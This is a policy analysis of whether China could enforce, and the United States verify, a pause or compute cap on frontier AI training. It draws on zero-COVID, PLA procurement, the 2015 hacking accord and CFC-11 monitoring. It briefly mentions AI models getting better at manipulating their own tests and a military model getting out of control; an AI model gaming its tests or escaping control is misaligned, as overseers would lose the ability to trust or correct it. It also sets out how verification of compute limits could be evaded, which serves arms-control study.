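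Many people saw zero-COVID as proof that no other government could match China's ability to mobilise. The Diplomat's *The Logic and Limitation of China's Zero COVID Policy* (2021) cites the political scientist Joseph Fewsmith's view that the United States lacks this capacity in a crisis. The policy's first two years support this, and even in 2022, before the policy failed, China kept up months of lockdowns that few other governments could have imposed. Huang, Li and Yin estimate that China saved 767,000 lives, after subtracting the deaths that followed when the policy ended.

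A pause on frontier training would be far easier to impose than zero-COVID. It would apply directly to about ten companies, which could keep using their chips to run existing models for customers, and their engineers would not be confined to their workplaces. Local governments would not have to test anyone or build quarantine centres, and few citizens would protest in the streets over a halt in AI progress. Since China sustained zero-COVID for nearly three years, it could very probably sustain a six-month pause.

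A second interpretation is that the policy depended on Xi's attention. The Diplomat (2022) argued that local officials enforced zero-COVID so fiercely to show loyalty to Xi rather than to protect public health. This explains how long the policy lasted better than the state's capacity to enforce it does. The neighbourhood staff and testing laboratories were still there in December 2022, when officials stopped using them because Xi had changed his mind.

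Xi would find it harder to give that much attention to a pause. Outbreaks kept bringing COVID back to his attention, whereas a pause that worked would produce no news. Officials who already tended to think the pause was temporary might stop enforcing it after a speech or two about catching up with America.

Institutions can partly replace a leader's attention. The one-child policy lasted from 1980 to 2015, under several leaders, because a large bureaucracy had staff and budgets devoted to it. An and Zhang similarly argue that neighbourhood organisations kept much of the power they gained under zero-COVID after the health codes had gone, because Beijing had written that power into general rules. A pause would probably last longer if a permanent office ran it and the staff's careers depended on it.

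The third interpretation is that local governments under pressure stop reporting accurately. Beijing could not watch all of them, so it judged them by whether they had outbreaks, and by late 2022 some had begun to hide outbreaks. They could not do so for long, because people fell ill and neighbouring provinces complained. No illness would reveal a secret training run, so local officials could hide one for much longer unless Beijing took its own measurements.

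### What would wear a pause down

Better training methods could do to a pause what Omicron did to zero-COVID. Suppose they cut the computing power needed for a given model by two-thirds each year. A training run that needs 32,000 chips for 90 days at the start would, after three years, need only

32,000 / 3³ ≈ 1,200 chips

Many more companies have 1,200 chips than 32,000, and inspectors would have to watch all of them. A Chinese pause might slow the invention of such methods in China, but Chinese engineers could still read about those invented elsewhere.

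Comparisons with other countries would also matter. They made zero-COVID look wise in 2020 and 2021, but pointless by the second half of 2022, when Australia, New Zealand and Singapore had reopened. If China paused AI development alone, comparisons with the United States would count against the pause from the first day, as each new American model appeared. If the United States paused too, the comparisons would do less harm, provided Beijing believed that the Americans had really stopped.

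Only Xi could openly end an AI pause, as only he could end zero-COVID. In May 2022 the premier, Li Keqiang, seemed to sympathise with businesses that complained about the controls, but could do nothing for them. Xi might end an AI pause in response to an American model that was clearly over the limit, an intelligence report of cheating, or a slump that made growth the priority again. He could act within days, and companies might resume work even sooner if they expected the pause to end.

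An agreement could require several months' notice before either country resumed training. A former official at China's disease control agency said of the end of zero-COVID that "even three days' notice would have been good". Notice would help only if somebody had already decided which tests a new model must pass and taught people to run them. If Xi had made the pause a matter of loyalty, officials would probably be as afraid to plan for its end as they had been to stock up on fever medicine during zero-COVID.

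## Whether limits would bind the army and the security services

Only Xi could extend an AI pause to the armed forces, because the agencies that regulate AI have no authority over them. The armed forces report to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and their chain of command joins the civilian ministries' only among the Party's top leaders.

The police and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, are formally part of the government, so an order from the State Council would cover them. But they help enforce the rules on everyone else, and they want AI for surveillance and spying. Few civilian officials would want to inspect them.

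### What the law leaves to the army

China's Cybersecurity Law applies to networks throughout the mainland, but Article 79 leaves the Central Military Commission to write its own security rules for the army's networks, according to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Under Article 54 of the 2021 Data Security Law, the rules for military data are likewise to be "separately formulated by the Central Military Commission", according to the text on the Cyber Policy Portal.

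These clauses cover only the security of networks and data, so they would not stop Beijing from applying an AI limit to the army. But Beijing usually includes such clauses in laws of this kind, and a law on compute limits would probably have one too. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

Suppose Beijing promised Washington that no Chinese training run would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the planning agency wrote this limit into a regulation that covered only civilian developers. If a military university trained a larger model, China would have broken its promise without anyone violating the regulation. The planning agency could report full compliance in good faith, because it could not inspect a military data centre.

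Both laws also apply secrecy rules to work that involves state secrets. A private lab with a military contract could presumably use those rules to turn away a civilian inspector who lacked the right clearance.

The security services have a different advantage, which is that they are regulators themselves. The Cybersecurity Law gives the police a regulatory role, and the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), translated by DigiChina, gives the state security agencies a role in regulating data. Network operators must give both "technical support and assistance" in protecting national security and investigating crimes. A lab would find it hard to refuse a request from its own regulator. If a state agency neglects its own cybersecurity duties, the Cybersecurity Law leaves it to a higher-level or other relevant agency to order a correction, and sets no fine.

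### Adapted commercial models

The army mostly seems to adapt models that others have built. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. None was for a major weapons system, though one unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away.

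Many later requests name a particular model. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a unit that wanted a DeepSeek-based system for translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images. Another wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, and a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range where it could carry out "intelligent attack". Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of military procurement documents from six months of 2025 that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models.

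The army may also have direct contact with the labs. Two US House committees reported in November 2026 that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and Zhipu, and did not say what the visitors discussed.

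Military researchers also use American models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that they have trained their own systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) explains that this method, called distillation, produces small specialised models that can run on local machines. Recorded Future (2025) reports that a state-owned defence institute has proposed a more ambitious model, trained on intelligence from satellites, intercepted signals and human sources.

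CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* identified 1,560 organisations that won military AI contracts in 2023 and 2024. The top winners were mostly state-owned companies and institutes with long-standing military ties. But CSET also found that among organisations that won at least two contracts, newcomers to defence work won 764 in total, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. A civilian regulator that wanted to follow the army's use of AI would have to watch hundreds of suppliers, most of them small.

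Public requests show what the army wants, which may differ from what it has. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish whether companies had built all the products in them. Secret programmes would not appear in such records, and the records contain much less information about the Ministry of State Security than about the army.

### Could the army train a frontier model?

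McFaul and Bresnick believe that private labs, not the government, are developing China's most capable models. To catch up, the army would need tens of thousands of chips and a team that had trained a very large model before.

Its known chip purchases are tiny by comparison. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to model radar and heat signatures. At the same speed per chip as in the earlier examples, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them

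10²⁶ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or about 500 years. The universities and institutes that bought 56 restricted chips in six months were buying on a similarly small scale, though C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that they obscured ties to military and intelligence bodies.

The army certainly has more chips than this. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) traced a network of 374 companies and institutions, including shell companies, through which the army kept acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. Nobody outside China has a good estimate of how many chips the army has in total. Its National University of Defense Technology also designed Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016, but mainly for scientific simulation. There is no public evidence of a military cluster large enough to train a frontier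 model.

The army could use chips it does not own. In July 2024, one army unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose owner could also supply Nvidia chips. China's state-owned phone companies run large computing clusters. One of them, China Telecom, said in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips, though the model was not at the frontier. The state can also requisition civilian equipment under a 2010 law on defence mobilisation.

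Experienced engineers would be harder to find outside the private labs, but the state has drafted scientists before. It staffed its nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s and 1960s by moving leading physicists into secret work, and some of them disappeared from public life for decades.

The army probably could not train a frontier model today without the private labs, but could probably do it within a year or two if it took over some of their staff and chips. A pause would make this easier, because engineers and training clusters would be idle. The army would also have more reason to try, since the labs would no longer be producing better models for it to adapt. To prevent this, Beijing would have to apply the limits to the labs' work for every customer, including the army, and bar the labs from lending out staff or chips to get around them.

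The army's dependence on the labs would also help enforcement. If Beijing stopped the ten or so leading developers from training larger models, the army's supply of better models would largely stop too, at least for a while. The army could still adapt existing models for translation, targeting or hacking. A limit on frontier training would therefore interfere with little of what it is known to be doing now, and the generals might object less than the labs would.

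### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement did not restrict ordinary spying. It is one of the few cases in which outsiders could partly measure the results after China promised the United States that it would restrain its own military and intelligence services.

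*Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, covers 72 groups of hackers that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 they broke into 262 networks, 182 of which belonged to American organisations. More than 70 break-ins were active in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers said in Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (June 2016) that China seemed to be keeping its promise.

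FireEye itself gave the accord only modest credit, because the fall had begun more than a year earlier. But Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives a figure of 40 for July 2015, two months before the accord. The share of the fall that had happened by then was about

(70 − 40) / (70 − 5) ≈ 46%

More than half of the decline therefore came later, and Lawfare puts the number at under ten a month from the autumn of 2015. This makes the accord, or the negotiations before it, look more important than FireEye suggested.

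The timing of the decline is uncertain, however. FireEye counted 60 to 70 active break-ins each month during 2014 but only 262 in over three years, so it must have counted many of them in several months. Some of the later decline may just be old break-ins ending. The hackers may also have become better at avoiding detection.

American pressure is another plausible cause of the fall in Chinese hacking. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five PLA officers with commercial hacking, and the fall began soon afterwards. John Carlin, who had overseen the department's work against economic espionage, pointed to those charges in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. The US government was also preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals weeks before the 2015 summit.

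Xi had his own reasons to rein in the army's hackers. His anti-corruption campaign targeted officers who used state resources for private ends, and at the end of 2015 he brought the army's cyber forces under a new central command. This reorganisation came too late to start the decline but may have helped keep the numbers low. All of these causes probably contributed, and the accord may have worked partly because Xi already wanted what it required.

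Even at the low point, 13 of the 72 groups were still breaking into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. FireEye doubted that Beijing directed all the groups to the same degree, since they ranged from military units to contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. It was also hard to tell which thefts broke the promise. Files on navigation technology, for example, could help either a missile designer or a company.

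The improvement did not last. In 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese hacking for commercial gain had continued, and a senior official at the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the accord's limits. That December the Justice Department charged two hackers it linked to the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security, and Britain and Australia also blamed the ministry. China denied the accusations, which came during a trade war, but they were detailed and came from several governments, so they are probably true.

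Many analysts think commercial hacking partly moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors. Restricted AI work could shift in the same way under a limit that restrained the army but did not mention the intelligence services.

### Biological weapons and human control

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, in 1984. The US State Department believes that China had an offensive programme before then and has said it lacks the information to tell whether China ever eliminated it. The department has also raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes, because the same work could serve defence or attack. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that Soviet intelligence blamed two outbreaks of disease in north-western China in the late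 1980s on an accident at a secret weapons plant.

None of this establishes a violation. China says it has never had such weapons, and no government has published proof that it has an offensive programme today. The convention has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001. China's record mainly shows that suspicion can last forty years when military laboratories are closed to outsiders and their work has both peaceful and military uses. Military AI research would raise the same difficulty.

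The closest China has come to a promise on military AI was in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement mattered as a precedent because China had suspended nuclear arms talks with the United States four months earlier. Xi was evidently able to make a commitment on behalf of the armed forces in a single meeting.

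The statement is poor evidence on compliance, though. It was not a treaty and included no means of checking it. Neither leader was likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war, so they gave up little by making the promise. The pledge that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 would go further by requiring a human in any major military action, but it is at least as hard to check. Probasco and colleagues think binding US–China commitments on AI that supports military decisions are unlikely. They still favour talks, which could produce some minimum technical standards.

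### When the diplomats did not know

Chinese diplomats sometimes know little about what the army is doing. On 11 January 2007 the PLA destroyed an old weather satellite with a missile, and the foreign ministry took twelve days to confirm it. In January 2011 the air force first flew its J-20 stealth fighter during a visit by the US defence secretary, Robert Gates. When Gates raised the flight with Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, the civilians in the room seemed surprised.

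After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, Biden said that Xi had not known it was there. The US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the day an American fighter shot the balloon down, but the Chinese defence ministry refused.

These cases rest largely on the impressions of American officials, and Chinese officials may have feigned ignorance. A leader may also approve a weapons programme without knowing when a test will take place. Still, the foreign ministry's slow response in 2007 is documented, and it suggests that diplomats could sincerely promise a limit without knowing that a military laboratory had already exceeded it.

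The planned channel for AI incidents could fail for the same reason. If a military model got out of control, the officers responsible would have to report it up their chain of command, and someone there would have to tell the civilians who deal with Washington, but each would have reasons to wait. The channel would probably work better if the Central Military Commission helped to staff it.

### What the purges say about Xi's control

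Xi has removed most of the men who used to run the armed forces with him. The dismissal of Zhang Youxia, then the country's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli in August 2026 left two active members on a commission that once had seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The Party expelled both men in September for "serious discipline and law violations", according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). Ruberry (2026) notes in *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’* that the accusations also included disloyalty.

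The other remaining member, Zhang Shengmin, helps oversee discipline in the armed forces. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that he joined the Politburo on 29 October. Until then, the purges had left the Politburo with no members from the PLA, according to Wu's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

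A leader who can do this to his top generals could almost certainly get them to accept a limit on AI. But Xi had promoted many of these men himself, some to the commission as recently as 2022. If they were as corrupt or disloyal as the Party says, he went years without knowing, or at least without acting on it. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that American intelligence had found missiles filled with water instead of fuel. If that is true, the army was hiding the state of its most important weapons from its commander.

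The purges may also make honest reporting less likely. Many senior posts seem to have gone to acting or unconfirmed officers, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026), and an officer waiting for confirmation has little reason to report a problem. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) concludes that the purges tighten Xi's control but raise doubts about whether the army is ready to fight.

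### One commander for both

The best reason to expect the army to obey is that Xi leads both the Party and the armed forces. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Central Military Commission has overall responsibility for its work, so Xi does not need its members to agree. He could have the commission issue a military order on the same day the State Council issued a civilian one. The legal exemptions would then matter much less, because the commission could write the AI limit into its own rules.

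The army has obeyed costly orders before. In 1998 Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, told it to give up its business empire, which ran from hotels to drug companies. Within about half a year it had handed over or closed thousands of businesses, partly in return for a larger budget. But many units kept earning money from hospitals, guest houses and property, and Xi had to order an end to these paid services in 2016. The army took nearly three years to comply with most of that order.

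A training run on a military network is much harder to find than a business that openly serves customers. A commander who wanted to please Xi might also think Xi privately expected the army to continue its AI research. Xi could reduce doubt about his intentions by sending military discipline inspectors to the main laboratories, along with a few engineers who could read a training log. They would still be checking their own service, and outsiders would have to decide how far to trust them.

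Xi might also exempt the army. He could slow the private labs to satisfy Washington while the army ran a small secret programme in case the United States cheated. China would then be choosing not to enforce the limit on the army, even though it could.

### Beijing's doubts about the Pentagon

Chinese leaders have equally good reason to ask whether a limit would bind the American military. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, has a supercomputer called El Capitan with about 44,000 AI-capable processors. Each has about the same peak speed as an H200. If they also worked at 40% of that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them

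10²⁶ / (44,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.7 million seconds

or about 66 days. The laboratory uses the machine mostly to simulate nuclear weapons, and there is no sign that it has secretly trained a frontier model. But no known Chinese military cluster comes close to this size.

The Pentagon depends on private labs, much as the PLA does. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An American limit with an exception for national security would leave Beijing unsure what those companies were training for the Pentagon.

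The two governments could make a deal easier to sign by exempting military work. The exemption would do little harm to a rule on safety testing, since a civilian chatbot would still have to pass its tests. But it would leave the main danger in place under a pause, because either government could move its best engineers into a military programme. A pause would therefore have to cover every large training run, whoever owned the chips, and Xi would need to sign it as chairman of the Central Military Commission as well as head of state.

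## Whether outsiders could tell that China was complying

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and American intelligence finds a cluster in Gansu province running one well over the limit. Washington would want to know whether Beijing ordered the run or failed to stop it. If Beijing lied about this cluster, it has probably lied about others, but it might help to close one it had lost track of.

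The US government already makes judgements about what Chinese AI companies are doing and whether Beijing knows. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation groundless.

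### Bad faith or weak control

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much one violation should raise suspicion. The numbers here are invented. Before anything happens, Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing signed in bad faith. If Beijing is cheating, Washington has a 60% chance of seeing a violation in a given year. If Beijing is honest, Washington may still see one, because a company or a province has evaded the rules. Call the chance of that v. After one violation, the chance of bad faith is

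(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × v)

If honest enforcement is leaky and v is 30%, the answer is about 46%. If honest enforcement leaks only 5% of the time, the answer is about 84%.

| Chinese enforcement | Violation seen if honest | Violation seen if cheating | Suspicion after a violation | Suspicion after a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 30% | 60% | 46% | 20% |
| Tight | 5% | 60% | 84% | 15% |
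| Tight, and good at hiding | 5% | 10% | 46% | 29% |

A government that is weak at enforcement can therefore cheat and blame a greedy province, an excuse that wouldn't be believable from a government known for total control. In China it is believable because provinces have so often broken central rules for their own gain.

But tight control also helps a state hide its own cheating. It can keep engineers from travelling, classify a data centre and punish anyone who talks. If these measures cut the chance of detection from 60% to 10%, a violation would again raise suspicion only to 46%, and a clean year would barely lower it from 30%. Washington would like Beijing to control companies well without being good at keeping secrets, but the same institutions do both. An engineer who needs permission to travel abroad would also find it hard to speak freely to an American inspector.

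An observer's initial suspicion also matters. An American official whose suspicion starts at 70% would raise it to 82% after one violation, even if Chinese enforcement misses some violations. Two honest analysts who start with different levels of suspicion could therefore recommend opposite responses to the cluster in Gansu.

### The gas from Shandong and Hebei

Outsiders have detected at least one large violation in China and then tracked its decline. The violation involved CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to expand insulating foam. In 1991 China joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out such gases, and all production was supposed to end by 2010.

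In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US agency NOAA, and colleagues reported in Nature that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group in London, then contacted foam makers and their suppliers in China. Of the 21 that answered, 18 admitted using CFC-11, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). Staff at a factory in Hebei said they received tips before central inspections and hid the materials.

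The environment ministry first promised punishment, according to China Daily's *Ministry reiterates zero-tolerance toward use of banned ozone-depleting substance*. By early August it was sending inspectors to foam companies around the country, Reuters reported in *China to crack down on illegal ozone-depleting substances* (2018). A letter from a Chinese embassy, quoted in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, said that officials had checked 19 foam companies, found the gas at one and were still investigating six.

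A year after Montzka's paper, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced much of the gas to its source. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded rising levels of CFC-11 in polluted air. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers' own account, explains that they used weather data to simulate how the polluted air had travelled. Four separate models pointed to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, give or take 3,000, an increase that accounted for 40–60% of the global rise.

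Beijing reacted badly to this, and a centre under the environment ministry replied that its inspections had shown significant use of CFC-11 was "impossible", according to Hou's *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (2019). Hu Jianxin of Peking University made a stronger objection. He said emissions on that scale implied that factories were using tens of thousands of tonnes a year, and asked who could be buying it all. Caixin reckoned that this would have exceeded China's whole production quota for the legal substitute. Rigby answered that a smaller increase could hardly explain what the stations had measured. Hu and Yao Bo, another Chinese scientist who had doubted the study, later worked on the international *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* by Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021).

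Beijing disputed the numbers but also tightened enforcement. China described the campaign in its *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which UNEP circulated. In the autumn of 2018 officials inspected 1,172 companies and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about $34,000 each. From June 2019 the ministry stationed permanent teams at all 16 plants that produced carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, as a by-product. It also gave provinces portable detectors, and manufacturers offered informants up to 500,000 yuan.

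NOAA (2021) summarises two papers, by Park and colleagues and by Montzka and colleagues, that measured what happened next.

| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

CFC-11 emissions never reach zero because old foam keeps leaking. Montzka said in a statement from CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, that the treaty appeared to have passed "a major test". Factories usually make CFC-12 alongside CFC-11, so *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (2026) suggests that the improvement has lasted.

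The crackdown may have caused less of the decline than its timing suggests. Measurements of related chemicals imply that illegal production was already falling during 2017 and 2018, so some of the decline may have begun before Montzka's paper. Wider pollution inspections in those years may already have been closing small chemical works. The three illegal factories described in China's report together held only about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11, less than 1% of the extra yearly emissions. Either most producers stopped before anyone caught them, or officials caught many more than they reported. Without the air samples, nobody abroad could have known that the crackdown had worked.

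### Why air sampling worked

CFC-11 drifted across the border, so scientists could measure it in South Korea and Japan without China's permission. No factory was legally producing it for foam, so a large new source was very hard to explain innocently. Beijing also had little to lose by enforcing the ban because foam makers had a legal substitute, and officials could monitor the raw material at 16 plants.

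The evidence becomes ambiguous again when part of an activity is legal. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* found that the region was still emitting about 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year. The treaty bans its use as a solvent but allows it as a raw material, so the emissions could come from a violation or from leaks at a lawful plant. Air sampling also can't make a government act. In 2023, eastern China emitted about 4,700 tonnes more HFC-23, another controlled gas, than China had reported for the whole country.

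The CFC-11 case also shows how a government's response can help outsiders tell weak enforcement from bad faith. Suppose an honest government stops a violation within a year of seeing the evidence 70% of the time, and a cheating one 20% of the time. The probability of cheating, 46% in the leaky case, then falls to about 20% if the violation stops and rises to about 70% if it continues. By that standard, Beijing's angry statements about CFC-11 mattered less than the fall in emissions. A cheating government could stop when caught and start again elsewhere, but it would need a place that foreign instruments didn't cover.

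### What a data centre gives off

Outsiders can look for an AI data centre's heat, and for the power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for enforcing AI agreements, gives about 10,000 H100-equivalents as the size of facility that outsiders can detect. That figure comes from a single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that scale but not how small a detectable site could be. According to the survey, researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough.

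A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would need roughly 32,000 chips, which is well above that figure if they were all in one place. Spread over a year, the same run would need about 8,000, which is below it. In both cases outsiders would see a legal data centre, and its heat would indicate how much power it used but not what the chips were computing. Under a cap, a satellite image would therefore be more like a reading of carbon tetrachloride, which can still be made legally for some uses, than one of CFC-11.

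A complete shutdown would change that, because any large warm data centre would then be suspicious. The blogger David (in Somerville) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the better tools that would let them reopen are not ready. This seems right, and it means the pause that is easiest to verify is also far more expensive than the one most people have in mind.

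Outsiders might also detect a violation too late. Scientists took about five years to notice the new CFC-11 and another year to trace it, and a developer could finish twenty 90-day training runs in five years. The ozone layer can tolerate some cheating, but a single large training run would take 32,000 chips, under 2% of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in China. An agreement could therefore fail even if it held for 98% of the country's computing power.

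### Three ways to check

On 24 November 2026, twelve Chinese, American and European researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). They begin with past cooperation and ask how governments can turn broad aims into claims that someone can check. For example, "no run this year used more than 10²⁶ FLOP" can be checked, unlike "our developers train responsibly". They treat oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary, and say that the methods vary in maturity.

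An accounting case shows that China can accept American inspectors. For years Beijing refused to let the US audit regulator examine Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York, citing state secrets among other reasons. A 2020 American law threatened to remove those companies from US exchanges. In 2022 more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong with full access to the files, and they found serious faults in seven of the eight audits they examined. A 1992 agreement on visits to Chinese prisons suspected of making goods for export carried no such threat, and Chinese officials left many requests to visit pending for years.

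**Oversight-based** verification relies on people who visit sites, read records and interview staff. China would have to list its large clusters, give inspectors access to them (including military ones) and offer some protection to engineers who answer honestly. The list would be hard to compile while owners have reason to hide smuggled chips. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have used such methods for decades, so this approach could start soonest. Its weakness is that inspectors can count chips but cannot see what the chips are computing.

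**Proof-based** verification asks the developer for evidence that others can test by computation. In one version, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular points during training and immediately hands over a fingerprint of each copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Inspectors later pick some stretches of training at random and repeat them to see whether they get from one saved copy to the next. Suppose the run has 10,000 stretches and the developer has falsified 5% of them. If inspectors repeat 60, the chance that they catch at least one false stretch is

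1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

and the check costs only 0.6% of the original computing.

Beijing would have to make its developers keep complete logs and hand over digital fingerprints during each run, before they know which parts inspectors will check. The two governments would also need a shared cluster where those parts could be repeated without either side stealing the model. Researchers have tested parts of this process, but no one is known to have carried it out between rival states on a frontier model. It would also prove only that a declared run happened as described, and would not detect a second run on undeclared chips.

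**Infrastructure-based** verification builds the check into the equipment. Chips might report their location, or devices on the cables might record or limit traffic. Large training runs need much faster links between chips than answering users does, so a data centre with slow links between small groups of chips could serve customers but not carry out large training runs. Training methods that need less traffic between chips would make this limit less effective.

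China would have to let such devices into data centres run by companies like Alibaba and Huawei, and stop the owners from tampering with them. It would be very suspicious of American hardware, having accused Nvidia in 2025 of selling chips with security flaws. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores ways to monitor what enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both countries trust. The two governments could also agree on an open design, build the devices together and each take a random sample apart. This approach is probably the furthest from use, though it would be the least intrusive once it worked.

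All three approaches need a capable Chinese state. If Beijing cannot get its developers to keep honest logs, it cannot prove that it is complying even when it is. *How to Catch a GPU* does not resolve how each country would check the other's domestic enforcement, and warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may become obstacles before technical limits do.

Limits on research would be even harder to check, because small experiments look like ordinary work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how such limits might be verified, and acknowledges that this kind of study could also help people evade them.

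### Threats, brakes and parallel efforts

The most ambitious proposals start from a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict large training runs and dangerous research while still letting people use today's models. Their plan would set training thresholds in FLOP, the number of computing operations used, and check compliance by tracking chips. It assumes that both governments already want the deal.

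*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual one. The audit case supports the use of pressure, because China opened the files when refusing would have brought a penalty by a set date. But a government that signs under threat is more likely to be looking for a way out. If the threat raised the starting chance of bad faith from 30% to 50%, one violation in the leaky case would raise that chance to 67% instead of 46%. The pressure would also have to continue after the signing, since it would be China's main reason to comply.

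In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the governments agree on early warning signs instead of negotiating a general speed limit. These signs could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their own tests, or a sudden jump in computing power. When the signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and have serious enough consequences that complying makes sense.

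This requires less of Beijing than a permanent cap would, and it gives companies time to prepare. Most of these signs, however, appear first inside a laboratory. Outsiders might notice the extra computing power, but they would depend on the Chinese state for the rest, and the state would depend on its companies. Wagman used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets rules in that field. The task force's members, which include the United States and China, assess whether one another's controls work. A similar review for AI could check whether China's reporting rules produce reports, which is easier to establish than whether its leaders are sincere.

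In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably not possible now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer out of self-interest and they share some testing methods. Talks would not require trust, because experts can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. Sheehan also opposes trading safety measures for looser chip controls, since a government that adopts a measure only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. Here he disagrees with Salib. Sheehan is probably right about safety testing, because a reluctant tester can easily run a weak test. Bargaining has a better chance of working for a cap on training, which depends less on enthusiasm and more on inspectors.

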